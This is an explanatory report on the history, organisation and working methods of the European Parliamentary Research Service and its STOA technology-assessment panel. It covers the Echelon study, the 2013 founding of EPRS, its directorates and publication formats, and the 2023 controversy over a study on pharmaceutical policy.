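# The European Parliamentary Research Service and STOA: history, mandate and work on artificial intelligence

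## How STOA began: technology advice for the Parliament, 1985 to 2013

The European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS) is the European Parliament's in-house research department. The Parliament created it in November 2013 as a directorate-general, a top-level department of its permanent, non-elected administration. EPRS officials write briefings, answer questions from Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) and study the likely effects of EU law. STOA, which dates from 1987, is a panel of MEPs who choose studies of science and technology and take political responsibility for them. STOA stands for Scientific and Technological Options Assessment, and the Parliament has kept the initials although the body has been called the Panel for the Future of Science and Technology since 2019. It has 27 members from 11 committees, according to *European Parliament*, a profile by EPTA, the network of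 Europe's parliamentary technology assessment bodies. In October 2024 the Panel re-elected the German MEP Christian Ehler as its chair (Filote and Furman, 2024, *Linking tech, science & policy*).

The officials who run the Panel's projects and events work in EPRS's Scientific Foresight Unit. The European Parliament's *STOA* (2014), a post on the EPRS blog, describes all of STOA as part of EPRS, though that description fits the officials better than the politicians.

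### Why MEPs wanted their own experts

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes EU laws. The Parliament examines each proposal in committee, amends it and votes on it, and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, also decides on it. Dick Holdsworth, then head of the STOA unit, observed in *STOA*, an account from the mid-1990s, that a growing share of these proposals concerned science or technology, and that the debate might turn on complex technical points. MEPs can seldom settle such points from their own knowledge, so they rely on experts. The experts closest to hand often work for the Commission, whose proposal is under review, or for an industry with a stake in the result. *The STOA Programme of the European Parliament*, written by Christine Wennrich at STOA in about 1995, says that independent reports mattered because the Parliament's job was to review what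 the Commission proposed.

Technology assessment examines a technology's likely effects and the policy choices it opens, to inform decision-makers. A typical assessment starts with a technology that scientists already understand fairly well, describes the problems and benefits it may bring in the medium and long term, and ends with policy options. Politicians then choose among them, which is why STOA has "options" in its name.

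*Taking Stock of TA in Europe and Abroad* traces Europe's parliamentary technology assessment bodies to an American model, the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress from the 1970s, though they differ from it in organisation, method and mission. Nielsen and Klüver also trace them to exchanges of knowledge within FAST, a European Commission forecasting programme. By their account, parliaments in Denmark, France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom acquired technology assessment institutions from the early 1980s, as did the European Parliament.

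### From Linkohr's report to a permanent programme

In October 1985 the Parliament adopted a report on setting up its own assessment office. The European Parliament's *History and mission* page names the report's author as Rolf Linkohr, a German MEP who served for 25 years, until 2004. EPTA's *Parliamentary Technology Assessment in Europe*, a 2012 handbook in which each institution describes itself, quotes the report's main argument that the standing committees and political groups had particular needs in technical decisions "which can be met only by an autonomous technology assessment office". The office was "to coordinate assessment work and award external contracts in support of its work". The report therefore called for a small body that could decide for itself what to ask outside researchers.

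In the same month, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a separate organisation from the EU with a wider membership, welcomed the preparatory studies for the plan and hoped that the design would provide for "the whole of democratic Europe" (PACE, 1985).

After the Parliament adopted the report, the decision to create an office still rested with its Bureau, which is made up of the President and Vice-Presidents and decides on internal organisation. In June 1986 the Bureau agreed to a more modest 18-month pilot project. STOA started work in March 1987. When the pilot ended in September 1988, the Bureau made the programme permanent on the condition that it serve all the standing committees.

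It is doubtful that this amounted to the autonomous office described in the 1985 report. Wennrich describes STOA as an "organ of Parliament" outside the committee structure, so the political groups' usual bargains over proportional representation did not automatically apply to its membership. This gave STOA some autonomy, but its staff worked in one of the Parliament's ordinary departments, the Directorate-General for Research, and the Bureau kept control of the rules.

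### How the early programme worked

The 1988 condition shaped the programme for about fifteen years. According to Holdsworth, the STOA Panel had one MEP from each of the Parliament's 20 committees and was chaired by Alain Pompidou, a French professor who sat on the research committee. Each year the committees sent in proposals, which the Panel turned into a workplan, giving priority to projects linked to pending legislation. The STOA unit then carried out the plan with universities, research institutes, laboratories, consultancies and individual researchers.

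Wennrich counted 15 research managers and researchers in the unit, plus staff for budgets and administration. Most of the 15 were outside experts, called "STOA Scholars" or Fellows, on contracts of one or two years, rather than officials of the Parliament. Since the main projects ran for a year, a Fellow might complete one or two and then leave. This kept the unit in touch with current research, but probably did little to help STOA retain knowledge from past projects.

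By the mid-1990s STOA had studied hazardous waste, biodiversity, renewable energy, nanotechnology and the future of the car, and in 1995 it ran a large project on the "information society". MEPs kept asking about the Mediterranean, so STOA studied forest fires, desertification and sea pollution there, and held a workshop on sea pollution in Cairo in November 1992. STOA also did much of the clerical work for cooperation with the national bodies in Europe. Together they formed the EPTA network in 1990 under the patronage of the European Parliament's President, following an idea from Lord Kennet of the British parliamentary office. From February 1992 STOA housed the network's full-time coordinator.

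The 1999 workplan shows how STOA served every committee in practice. *European Parliament Bureau approves STOA's 1999 work plan*, from CORDIS, the EU's information service on research, records that the Bureau approved 12 projects that January for 11 committees. The research committee had two, on genetically modified food and on water management. The other ten had one each, including satellite navigation for transport, the sale of medicines on the internet for legal affairs, protective equipment at work for petitions, and machine translation for culture. This was fair to the committees, but it spread a small programme very thin.

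### The Echelon study

STOA's best-known early project began as a general study of surveillance and policing technology, which the British MEP Glyn Ford proposed in 1996 and the Panel took up. Steve Wright wrote the interim report, *An Appraisal of Technologies of Political Control*, which STOA issued in January 1998. Two of its pages dealt with Echelon, a network that the United States ran with the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand to intercept telephone calls, faxes and e-mails. Wright wrote that Echelon was aimed mainly at non-military targets and worked by collecting messages in bulk and "siphoning out what is valuable using artificial intelligence aids like Memex".

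Journalists had already written about Echelon, but *The ECHELON Affair* (Piodi and Mombelli, 2014), a history written for the Parliament's archives, notes that the claim now appeared for the first time in a semi-official document. MEPs cited it in a series of parliamentary questions during 1998 and 1999. The Commission replied that the matter was outside its remit and that it could not act on unofficial information. The Council, asked once, said that it was "not aware of the matters mentioned by the Honourable Member". In September 1998 the Parliament passed a first, cautious resolution, which mentioned Echelon only in passing. It accepted that electronic surveillance had a "vital role" against terrorism and organised crime, and called for democratic control over such surveillance.

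A second STOA study, in five volumes, followed in 1999 and examined economic espionage. It listed cases in which American agencies had reportedly intercepted the business calls of European firms, including Airbus's talks with Saudi Arabia over a contract that went to Boeing and McDonnell Douglas. The civil liberties committee heard the findings in February 2000. Its chairman, Graham Watson, asked companies that had been spied on to come forward, because the study lacked enough detail on such cases. STOA could gather what researchers and reporters knew, but it had no power to compel governments or companies to provide information.

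After a plenary debate in March 2000, in which the Commission passed on the US State Department's denial of industrial espionage, the Parliament set up a temporary committee. It worked for a year and sent missions to Paris, London and Washington. Its report, by the German MEP Gerhard Schmid, conceded that formal proof was lacking but held that the Echelon system's existence was "no longer in doubt", according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Echelon interception system* (2001). The Parliament adopted the resulting resolution on 5 September 2001 by 367 votes to 159, with 39 abstentions (European Parliament, 2001).

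In 2002 the Parliament passed another resolution, criticising how the Commission and the Council had followed up the first. The study therefore had a large effect on the Parliament but rather little on the other institutions. Even its effect on the Parliament depended on press interest, persistent MEPs, and confirmation from American sources, before the 2000 hearing, that Echelon existed, none of which STOA supplied. The study is also atypical, because few studies by any parliamentary office have led so clearly from two pages of text to the creation of a dedicated committee.

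### New rules, 1999 to 2009

For its first twelve years, STOA operated under separate Bureau decisions. In October 1999 the Bureau approved a consolidated text of these decisions. In January 2003 it adopted the first STOA Rules, which defined STOA, described its bodies and set the conditions for projects. These rules applied only until the parliamentary term ended in 2004.

The Rules that the Bureau adopted in April 2004 changed much more. CORDIS's *New rules for Parliament's scientific and technological options assessment unit* describes them as they came into operation that July. The Bureau cut the Panel to 15 voting members: the Vice-President of the Parliament responsible for STOA, four MEPs from the industry and research committee, and two from each of five other committees. The old principle of one seat per committee was gone. By 2012 the five were employment, environment, internal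 market, transport and agriculture. Civil liberties, the committee that had held the Echelon hearing, had no seat, and neither did legal affairs. They could still propose projects, but MEPs from other committees decided on them. (The Bureau has enlarged the Panel since, beginning in 2015.)

The way STOA found researchers also changed. Until 2004 the Parliament published a call for expressions of interest every three years and chose candidates for contracts from a list of those who answered. Under the new Rules each study needed a public call for tenders, and the winner had to assemble a team from several scientific institutions in several member states. This opened the competition and made it harder for one national school of thought to dominate a study. It also made bidding more demanding, and an interim report by a single author, like Wright's, would have been hard to commission under these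 rules.

The reform also introduced outside review. The Panel could ask independent scientists whether a request for an assessment was sound before calling for tenders, and could ask them to judge the quality of the finished study. Both reviews were optional, and the politicians on the Panel decided whether to use them.

The first chair under these Rules was Philippe Busquin, a former EU Commissioner for research. The Panel elected him in December 2004, as Times Higher Education's *Busquin to head Parliament's scientific assessment panel* (2004) reported. Members met at least six times a year, according to CORDIS's version of the same notice, and a three-member STOA Bureau, separate from the Parliament's Bureau, worked within the Panel.

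The Bureau made smaller amendments to the Rules in May and November 2009. STOA's mission gained a European dimension, which included help for technology assessment in the member states, especially the newer ones. The Panel got a second vice-chair. In addition to passing the existing tests, proposals now had to fit priorities the Panel had already set, so that it could steer the programme rather than only choose among the proposals it received. In May 2010 the Panel voted for a first set of priorities, which led to large projects on eco-efficient transport, natural resources and the security of electronic government.

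Also in 2009, STOA signed multi-year framework contracts with groups of research institutes. ITAS, an institute in Karlsruhe, led one of these groups, the European Technology Assessment Group, according to the German parliament's assessment office, TAB (2014). The groups covered a broad range of fields and were available for new work, which was presumably quicker than finding a new team each time.

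### What STOA could not do by 2013

By 2012 the STOA secretariat was a unit in the Directorate-General for Internal Policies, and it still carried out the Panel's decisions with the help of contractors. The 1985 report had intended this arrangement, so it is unfair to call it a failure, but it limited STOA because most of the knowledge of a subject stayed with the institutes it hired. When a contract ended, an MEP with a follow-up question could not count on finding anyone at the Parliament who had done the research.

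The output was small for a parliament with some 20 committees. STOA's chapter in the 2012 handbook lists six recently completed projects and the three large ones that followed from the 2010 vote. It also lists four new projects, on cloud computing and social networks, the measurement of scientific performance, food for ten billion people, and methanol as a fuel. Artificial intelligence is not among them. Events were easier to produce. The same chapter lists 13 workshops between March 2011 and October 2012, not counting those tied to projects, and an annual lecture whose speakers had included Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web.

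STOA's process was also slow. The three large projects were still running two years after the Panel had voted on their themes. The Panel had to select a request before it could go on to wait for a contractor, and could also change it, merge it with another or reject it. This process suited long-term questions, such as how Europe might cut transport emissions over decades, but it could not help an MEP who needed a figure checked before a committee meeting the next morning. The STOA Rules never gave the unit that task. They covered studies for committees and other parliamentary bodies, forums, and support for assessment in the member states.

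Early in 2014, just after moving into the new EPRS, STOA's secretariat surveyed the 15 MEPs on the Panel and a sample of the Parliament's staff. EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* reports that the MEPs regarded STOA as a credible source but saw room for better information, formats and promotion, especially to MEPs outside the Panel. The MEPs who answered were in charge of the programme, so their criticism probably deserves more weight than their praise.

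## The creation of EPRS in 2013 and its organisation since

STOA could not give MEPs quick answers, and until 2013 the rest of the Parliament's administration did little better. The Library had offered individual MEPs a modest briefing service since 2009. *Creating the new European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS)* (Christie, 2014) describes the people who ran it as largely generalists who had to move from topic to topic. On 1 November 2013 the Parliament set up EPRS to do this work with more staff and with specialists.

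### Why Klaus Welle wanted a research service

The idea came from Klaus Welle, a German Christian Democrat who was the Parliament's Secretary-General, its most senior official, from March 2009 to the end of 2022. Anthony Teasdale, the first Director-General of EPRS, explains Welle's motives in a chapter of the Martens Centre's *Liber Amicorum*, a book of essays for Welle's 60th birthday, also titled *Making Europe Happen*. Teasdale had first-hand knowledge of the project, but he was writing in honour of a friend, and he gives Welle nearly all the credit.

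By his account, Welle believed that a parliament independent of the executive needed its own means of analysing policy, and he wanted the separation of powers to extend to this work. MEPs negotiate new laws with the Commission and the Council. If they also had to rely on the Commission, the Council's secretariat or national governments to learn what those laws would do, they would be in a state of "intellectual dependence".

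The Lisbon Treaty made this more pressing from December 2009 by putting the Parliament on an equal footing with the Council across far more of EU law. Christie points out that ministers in the Council could call on their national administrations, while an MEP typically had one or two research assistants.

Welle had been working towards this for a decade. As secretary-general of the EPP Group, the largest political group in the Parliament, he secured more policy staff for all the groups. He then ran the Directorate-General for Internal Policies from 2004 to 2007 and gave the committees more staff and support from the new policy departments. As chief of staff to the Parliament's President, he worked on plans for a directorate that would help committees judge the likely effects of the Commission's proposals. That directorate opened in autumn 2011, but individual MEPs still had only the Library's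 briefing service.

Welle looked to the United States for a model of a powerful legislature that no government controls. Martin Westlake, who wrote another chapter in the Martens Centre volume, remembers hearing in 2009 that the new Secretary-General was spending a lot of time reading books about American politics. The founders of EPRS studied the Congressional Research Service, which had about 700 staff, and the research services and libraries of the German, French, British and Italian parliaments. They concluded that analysts should specialise, so that MEPs would trust them, but also change posts, so that nobody came to monopolise an issue, though the two aims are hard to combine. They took the idea of a single hotline for MEPs' requests from the German Bundestag. The American service was only a partial model, and EPRS was never close to it in size. EPRS started with less than a third of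 the American service's staff, although it served 751 MEPs, compared with 535 members of Congress.

*The European Parliamentary Research Service*, by Wolfs of KU Leuven, gives a more political explanation. It describes a struggle between two ideas of the Parliament. Some wanted a legislature with strong political groups, like most national parliaments in Europe. Others thought the main dividing line ran between the EU institutions, as it does between Congress and the President in Washington. Wolfs takes the creation of EPRS as a sign that the second view had prevailed. The difference matters in practice because a parliament can give research money to the groups, whose staff work for a party, or to a neutral service open to every member. Welle does not clearly belong to either side, since he had earlier fought for more group staff.

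There was also support among MEPs. A joint working group of the Parliament's Bureau and its Budgets Committee reviewed the help that MEPs received and recommended better "independent scientific advice" for them and more analytical support for scrutiny of the executive. On 17 April 2013 the full Parliament made both points in a resolution on its own budget for 2014. Parltrack's *2014 budget* records that the resolution passed by 524 votes to 103, with 45 abstentions. Most of the resolution was about saving money, though. MEPs cut five million euros from the Secretary-General's draft and called for further savings through redeployment and through cooperation with the EU's two advisory committees.

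### How the Parliament put EPRS together

Teasdale recalls an official dinner in Strasbourg in 2012 at which Welle sketched the plan on the back of a menu card. At the top he wrote "New EP research service?", with lines to "Research for Members", "Library" and "Impact Assessment". These became the three original directorates of EPRS.

The Bureau also had an administrative reason for the change. The Directorate-General for the Presidency had accumulated unrelated tasks, including security, the Library and the work of the lawyer-linguists. In May 2013 the Bureau was looking for a more rational arrangement, and it could move the Library out and build a research service of about 200 people around it.

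The Library, which dates from the early 1950s, moved to EPRS from the Directorate-General for the Presidency. The Directorate for Impact Assessment and European Added Value came from the Directorate-General for Internal Policies, where Teasdale had run it in 2012 and 2013. Teasdale calls the Members' Research Service "entirely new", a slight overstatement, since it grew out of the Library's briefing service and took many of its staff.

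EPRS had just over 220 staff at its launch, according to Christie. About a third of them worked in the Members' Research Service, a third in the Library and a sixth in impact assessment. The rest belonged to two units that served the whole directorate-general, one for strategy and coordination and one for resources.

Christie writes that the Parliament built EPRS mainly by reallocating existing resources, "so far as possible in a budgetarily neutral way". Much of the reallocation was from the Library. According to the European Parliament's *Annual Activity Report 2016*, the core library service went from 75 staff in 2013 to 31 in 2016, and most of the others moved to the Members' Research Service. Another 60 people came from the EU's advisory bodies, the Committee of the Regions and the European Economic and Social Committee, and in return EPRS does research for them. The original plan was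 to transfer up to 80, but the Parliament and the two committees settled on 60 and completed the transfer at the beginning of 2016. These moves largely explain how EPRS could grow without much new money for the EU institutions as a whole.

At the end of 2016 EPRS had 339 people, including 255 officials, 57 contract staff, 14 agency workers and 6 national experts on secondment. Teasdale gives a total of 315 in slides from 2019. The apparent fall may only reflect a different way of counting, because the 2016 total would be 319 without agency workers and seconded experts. The Parliament's current web pages on EPRS give no headcount, so the 2019 total is the latest available.

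EPRS managed a small budget. It began 2016 with 9.0 million euros, gave up 1.3 million during the year and committed 97% of the remaining 7.7 million. This cannot have included salaries, since it comes to less than 23,000 euros per staff member. It paid for things like outside studies, subscriptions, work on the archives and travel for invited experts.

### The four directorates

EPRS now has a fourth directorate, for resources, which took over and expanded the work of a single unit. The table is based on the European Parliament's *Directorate-General for Parliamentary Research Services* page, as of June 2026, and the description on the EPRS blog.

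| Directorate | Main work | Director |
|---|---|---|
| Members' Research Service | Answers requests from individual MEPs and writes briefings on EU policy for all of them | Sarah Sheil |
| Impact Assessment and Foresight | Helps committees examine proposed and existing EU laws, and studies longer-term developments | Kajus Hagelstam |
| Library and Knowledge Services | Runs the reading rooms, collections and databases, and answers questions from the public | Franck Debié |
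| Resources | Manages the staff, money and other resources of EPRS | Jutta Schulze-Hollmen |

The Members' Research Service began with five units, for economic, structural, citizens', budgetary and external policies. These units matched how the rest of the administration grouped the Parliament's committees, so each analyst's field roughly corresponded to the work of particular committees. The directorate later gained a sixth unit, for digital policies.

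Impact Assessment and Foresight has more varied tasks. When the Commission proposes a law, it usually attaches an impact assessment, which estimates what the law would cost and achieve. The Ex-Ante Impact Assessment Unit checks the quality of that assessment for the committee in charge. At the committee's request, it can also assess the effects of major amendments that MEPs are considering, which the Commission's assessment does not cover. The Ex-Post Evaluation Unit looks at how existing laws have worked. The European Added Value Unit writes European added value assessments, which estimate what the EU would gain from a law that MEPs want the Commission to propose.

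Another unit in the same directorate follows the European Council, the body of national heads of state or government that sets the EU's general direction. The unit keeps a running list of the commitments leaders make at summits and checks what became of them. It is perhaps the unit closest to Welle's idea of a parliament that monitors other institutions itself.

The directorate has also taken on more work about the long term. The Parliament added a Global Trends Unit in April 2015 to track economic, social and political changes around the world. The directorate now has a Policy Foresight Unit, and its own name includes "Foresight" in place of "European Added Value".

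Some of the Library's older tasks have moved to other parts of Parliament's administration. The Transparency Unit, which handled public access to documents and the register of lobbyists, joined the Directorate-General for the Presidency in November 2016. The Archives Unit also left, and the European Parliament's annual report on its archives for 2023 places it in a directorate attached to the Secretary-General. The Library directorate kept the citizens' enquiries service, which answers letters from the public and has little to do with research for MEPs.

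### STOA inside EPRS

STOA's secretariat moved from the Directorate-General for Internal Policies to the impact assessment directorate. In 2014 the Parliament created a Scientific Foresight Service beside it, and the two make up the Scientific Foresight Unit, according to EPTA's comparative table. The Panel elected that year endorsed a new strategy for STOA, with more research by the unit's own officials, more attention to foresight, shorter projects and wider distribution of results. The strategy addressed the old programme's slowness and its dependence on contractors, but it only partly reduced that dependence, as outside experts still carry out most of the projects.

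The Panel kept its political role, and the officials in the unit carry out its decisions, as EPTA's profile of STOA explains. The Panel meets monthly in Strasbourg, and the public can watch online. The STOA Bureau prepares these meetings. It consists of the Vice-President of the Parliament responsible for STOA, and a chair and two vice-chairs whom the Panel elects. The Panel also reports to the Parliament's Bureau every year. The unit's officials work both for the MEPs who choose the projects and for a Director-General who manages their posts.

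STOA has never had much money for projects. An undated page by the European Geosciences Union lists a budget of 650,000 euros a year, enough for six studies at the maximum price of 100,000 euros each. These figures are probably some years old.

In 2015 the Parliament's Bureau raised the number of MEPs on the STOA Panel from 15 to 24. The activity report for 2016 lists 25, from nine committees. The extra member is probably the Vice-President responsible for STOA, who sits on the Panel by right. The number later rose to 27, from 11 committees. These were the Vice-President, six MEPs from the industry and research committee, three each from environment, internal market, employment, transport and agriculture, and one each from civil liberties, legal affairs, culture, regional development and international trade. A listing from 2026 has 28 MEPs from 12 committees, so one more committee may have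 gained a seat since EPTA's profile was written.

This enlargement corrected a weakness in the 2004 Rules, which had given the civil liberties and legal affairs committees no seat. Both committees deal with questions that new technology constantly raises, such as surveillance and liability for damage. Their influence is still limited because each has one vote, while the industry and research committee has six.

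Christian Ehler chairs the Panel and works with Victor Negrescu, the Romanian Vice-President responsible for STOA (ERA Portal Austria, *STOA publishes annual report for 2024*, 2025). Marcus Scheuren, an official, heads the unit's secretariat, according to his OECD biography, *Marcus Scheuren*. The unit also hosts STOA's Centre for Artificial Intelligence and the European Science-Media Hub, which links scientists, politicians and the media. Teasdale's plans for the 2019 to 2024 parliamentary term included developing the Hub.

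### New management after 2022

Teasdale, who had run EPRS from the start, retired at the end of June 2022. Etienne Bassot, the director of the Members' Research Service, stood in until Anders Rasmussen, a Danish official, took over as Director-General in November. Welle, who had conceived EPRS, left at the end of the year, and Alessandro Chiocchetti succeeded him as Secretary-General.

*History and Memory in the European Parliament* (Kaiser, 2025) contains the harshest criticism of what followed. Wolfram Kaiser, a professor at the University of Portsmouth, headed the European Parliament History Service part-time from April 2022 to April 2024. Welle had started the service as a team within EPRS. It organised events, wrote briefings on the Parliament's past and commissioned studies based on the Parliament's archives. It had three full-time staff and belonged to the Members' Research Service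 from May 2023.

In 2024 Rasmussen moved the History Service to another directorate, renamed it HIST and relocated it from Brussels to Luxembourg. Kaiser writes that its expert staff returned to academia and that two librarians without expertise in the field replaced them. Ten months after Kaiser's contract ended, the service still had no new head. He says Rasmussen advised the responsible director to limit the service's work to factual timelines and perhaps a few outside studies.

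Kaiser draws a much broader conclusion from this, calling Rasmussen "a relentless bureaucratic technocrat" who had no interest in EPRS's original task of building up the Parliament's own expertise. In Kaiser's view, Rasmussen and Chiocchetti cared about administrative process and producing legislation, but hardly at all about policy content or the Parliament's wider role in democracy. He also alleges that both men owed their posts to a backroom deal among some political groups.

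The administration's reasons for the move are available only in Kaiser's account, and he plainly does not believe them. They were to "regularize" the service and to comply with an agreement with Luxembourg on how the Parliament divides its staff between its sites. Both have some basis, since the History Service was an unusual team under a part-time academic on a temporary contract, and the Archives Unit, whose papers the service used, was based in Luxembourg when it was part of EPRS. But they do not explain why the service should lose its historians or go so long without a head.

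The official mandate of EPRS has not changed. On its *About EPRS* page, as it stood in July 2026, the European Parliamentary Research Service still promises "independent, objective and authoritative analysis", the words it has used since its launch, and "specialist internal expertise" in all policy fields. This is weak evidence of how managers behave, but it shows that the new leadership has not openly given up the founding aim. EPRS also remained a separate directorate-general when the Parliament regrouped its other policy staff. The Publications Office of the European Union's *EU Whoiswho* (2025) lists it in November 2025 beside newer directorates-general for fields such as economy and industry or cohesion and agriculture.

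Kaiser is a credible source on what happened to his own team, though he has a personal grievance, and he offers much less evidence about the other 300 or so people in EPRS. He reports that feedback on the History Service was entirely positive, but also that EPRS did not systematically collect information on how much people used its work. In his view, the service was so easy to change because the Parliament had invested little in it and had hired outside academics on temporary contracts. Most of EPRS, however, consists of permanent officials, and nearly all MEPs have used it, so a Director-General would find it much harder to weaken.

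STOA has some further protection, because the Parliament's Bureau sets its Rules and its programme belongs to a Panel of MEPs. This protection is incomplete. Several vice-presidents and other MEPs lobbied unsuccessfully for the History Service, and the Scientific Foresight Unit likewise depends on the Director-General for its staff.

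## How a request becomes an answer or a published study

The Director-General manages EPRS staff, but MEPs determine much of their work through requests. An individual MEP can ask the Members' Research Service a question, and a committee can ask the Directorate for Impact Assessment and Foresight for help. Either can also propose a project to the STOA Panel. These projects take far longer and usually end in a study by outside researchers.

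### An MEP's question

According to its mission statement, EPRS serves MEPs, their staff and, "where appropriate", committees. An assistant can therefore use it on an MEP's behalf. The question should concern EU policy, which is a broad field, and unlike a STOA proposal, it does not have to compete with others for selection. An analyst who specialises in the subject writes the reply.

The reply is what the European Parliament's *Sources* page, a guide to its research departments, calls "tailored confidential briefing material". An MEP can therefore check a doubtful argument or ask about a rival's amendment without colleagues finding out, but outsiders cannot judge whether the answers are accurate or neutral. EPRS's public description of its services gives no deadline for a reply.

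Between 2014 and 2019 EPRS answered 16,500 of these enquiries, from 93% of MEPs, according to Teasdale. That is about 3,300 a year, or about 24 per participating MEP over the whole term, though a few heavy users may account for many of them. The Library handled nearly 100,000 reference requests in the same period. These figures are seven years old and measure only demand, but they are still good evidence that MEPs of nearly all political views found the service worth trying.

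### Work for committees

The support EPRS gives a committee depends on how far a law has progressed. At the proposal stage, the Ex-Ante Impact Assessment Unit reviews the evidence in the Commission's impact assessment and leaves policy decisions to MEPs. Anglmayer (2023) did this in *Revision of the EU pharmaceutical legislation* for two proposals, a directive on medicines and a regulation on how the EU authorises and supervises them. The briefing set out strengths and weaknesses in the Commission's assessment and was published in September 2023, about two months before the environment and health committee was due to discuss amendments.

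A European added value assessment usually comes before the Commission has proposed a law, when MEPs want to ask it to do so. Estimating the gains from such a law is more awkward for a neutral service than reviewing someone else's figures, because the MEPs who want the law would clearly benefit from a large estimate.

The Ex-Post Evaluation Unit takes over once a law is in force. EPRS did some form of evaluation work for 20 committees between 2014 and 2019. EPRS officials do the research and bring in outside experts if necessary, according to the EPRS *About* page. EPRS normally publishes the results, so a law's supporters and opponents can both use them.

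### What the policy departments do

Committees also get research from Parliament's policy departments, whose studies readers often credit to EPRS by mistake. These departments belong to other directorates-general, and each serves a fixed set of committees. For example, one covers industry, environment and health, and another covers transport, employment and housing. According to the European Parliament's *Policy departments and other sources of expertise available to committees*, they also work for delegations, the President, the Parliament's Bureau and the Secretary-General.

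Policy department staff write some papers themselves. A committee's coordinators, the MEPs who lead for each political group, decide whether to request an outside study, which the policy department then commissions and oversees. The departments also draft speaking points for the Parliament's office-holders, which brings them closer to day-to-day politics than an EPRS analyst writing a briefing for all MEPs.

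This route suits a committee in a hurry better than STOA does, because the committee's coordinators can order a study for its own needs, while a STOA proposal has to satisfy a Panel of MEPs from many committees.

### A proposal to the STOA Panel

Any committee or individual MEP can propose a STOA project. Under Article 6 of the STOA Rules, which STOA's *Projects* page summarises, the Panel considers four things:

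- how relevant the subject is to the Parliament's work;
- the proposal's scientific and technological interest;
- its strategic importance and its fit with the Panel's priorities;
- the availability of scientific evidence on the same subject.

The last criterion could count for or against a request. Researchers need evidence to review, but there is little point in paying them to repeat an existing study.

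The STOA Bureau usually makes a recommendation, and the Panel decides, sometimes quickly. In January 2024 the Italian MEP Patrizia Toia proposed a study on how to design the EU's next research programme, and the Panel discussed and approved it at a single meeting, according to minutes by STOA (2024). Her proposal was for a foresight study, a type of project that looks 20 to 50 years ahead and includes unlikely outcomes.

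The Panel settles the specifications and assigns one of its members to lead on the study. The Scientific Foresight Unit then finds a contractor. Some contractors have long worked for STOA. ITAS, for example, has since 2005 coordinated a group of institutes whose reports range from briefings to long studies on subjects such as hydrogen for industry, according to ITAS's *Policy advice to the European Parliament*.

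When the work is done, and sometimes earlier, the researchers present it at a Panel meeting. STOA also offers a presentation to the committees concerned, according to EPTA. This matters because most of the MEPs who will amend a law on the subject do not sit on the Panel.

The finished study does not express the view of STOA, EPRS or the Parliament. *Improving public access to medicines and promoting pharmaceutical innovation* (Gamba, Magazzini and Pertile, 2023) carries the standard disclaimer that its content is "the sole responsibility of its author(s)" and not an official position of the Parliament. Three economists from universities in Milan, Pisa and Verona wrote it at the Panel's request, and an official of the Scientific Foresight Unit managed it.

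Readers easily mistake the views in a study for those of STOA or EPRS. Prescrire International's *Revision of European pharmaceutical legislation* (2025), an article in a drug bulletin, reprinted long extracts from the study and attributed its options to the Panel. Where the economists had written "to the best of our knowledge", the editors added a note that "our" meant STOA's. The bulletin had earlier run a headline saying EPRS was "in favour of" a European medicines infrastructure. The mistake is understandable, since EPRS and STOA are both named on the study's cover and the authors' names come several pages later.

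### Formats, references and websites

EPRS says it produces nearly 1,000 publications a year, about the same rate as in 2014 to 2019. Most are short. The lengths in the table come from *European Parliament Research Service (EPRS)* (Dunn, 2016), a post on a University of Leicester staff blog, and may have changed since.

| Format | Code | Length | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| At a glance | ATA | 2 pages | Prepares MEPs for a plenary session or reviews one |
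| Briefing | BRI | Up to 12 pages | Follows a proposal or appraises an impact assessment |
| In-depth analysis | IDA | Up to 36 pages | Treats one subject at more length |
| Study | STU | Often longer; the medicines study has 107 pages | Reports a full research project |

In a reference such as EPRS_ATA(2026)797062, EPRS is the department, ATA the format code and 2026 the year. The last part is the Parliament's own document number without its full stop. For example, Gamba and colleagues' study has PE 753.166 on its cover and EPRS_STU(2023)753166 as its reference. A paper from a policy department has a different prefix, such as IPOL for internal policies, so checking the prefix is the quickest way to avoid crediting it to EPRS.

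The European Parliament's *Plenary round-up* (2026), written by three EPRS authors, reviews the second plenary session of November. It takes about eight minutes to read and has an annex showing how each political group voted.

For years the main place to find this research was the Think Tank site, a portal for every research department in the Parliament. EPRS also has a blog, where it publishes its own work and occasional guest posts, including some from the policy department for external relations. Both are convenient, but they mix work from different departments.

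By mid-November 2026 the Parliament also had a site called "European Parliament Research". Its home page presents EPRS notes next to articles from the policy departments, on subjects such as farm spending and a possible digital levy. The Parliament probably created it by enlarging and renaming the EPRS site between July and November. In July EPRS still had a site under its own name with several of the same headings, and the new site's internal addresses contain "eprsweb". The home page has no opening date or notice that the site replaces the Think Tank site, and the PDF files are still on the Parliament's main website.

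### The pharmaceutical study of 2023

Influential MEPs disliked the conclusions of the medicines study. The Commission had proposed its reform of EU pharmaceutical law that year, and the study dealt with the reform's central issue of how to reward companies for developing medicines while keeping the medicines affordable.

The economists reviewed more than 230 publications and interviewed 24 people, six of them from the pharmaceutical industry. They found that patents and other exclusive rights had helped bring important medicines to market. But the reward from these rights depends on the size of the market, so they do little for rare diseases or new antibiotics, and they can keep prices high. Of five options, the economists preferred the most ambitious, which combined joint EU purchasing, shorter exclusive rights paired with new incentives for neglected needs, and a public body to develop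 medicines.

Simona Gamba presented the study to the Panel on 19 October 2023. EFPIA, the European pharmaceutical industry's federation, then sent comments on it to the STOA secretariat and to two EPP Group MEPs: Christian Ehler, the Panel's chair, and Pernille Weiss. Weiss sat on the Panel and was one of two MEPs steering the reform through Parliament. Her draft report was closer to the industry's position than the study was, according to Science|Business' *EU Parliament science panel to update rules after pharma report controversy* (2023). Ehler and Weiss both sent in questions for the economists, mostly about methods and evidence.

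The study appeared on the Parliament's website on 27 October. Three days later it was gone.

Transparency campaigners asked whether Weiss and Ehler had put political pressure on the secretariat. ForumDD, an Italian forum on inequality, published its own copy of the study and called on MEPs to make sure the industry had not interfered. The forum had a stake because it had campaigned since 2019 for a public medicines body like the one the economists recommended. Pharma-Brief's *Stoppten EU Parlamentarier\*innen kritischen Bericht zu Pharmaforschung?* (2023), an article in the newsletter of a German campaign group, reported that Weiss had asked STOA not to publish until the economists had answered her questions. It also reported that both MEPs denied any part in removing the study.

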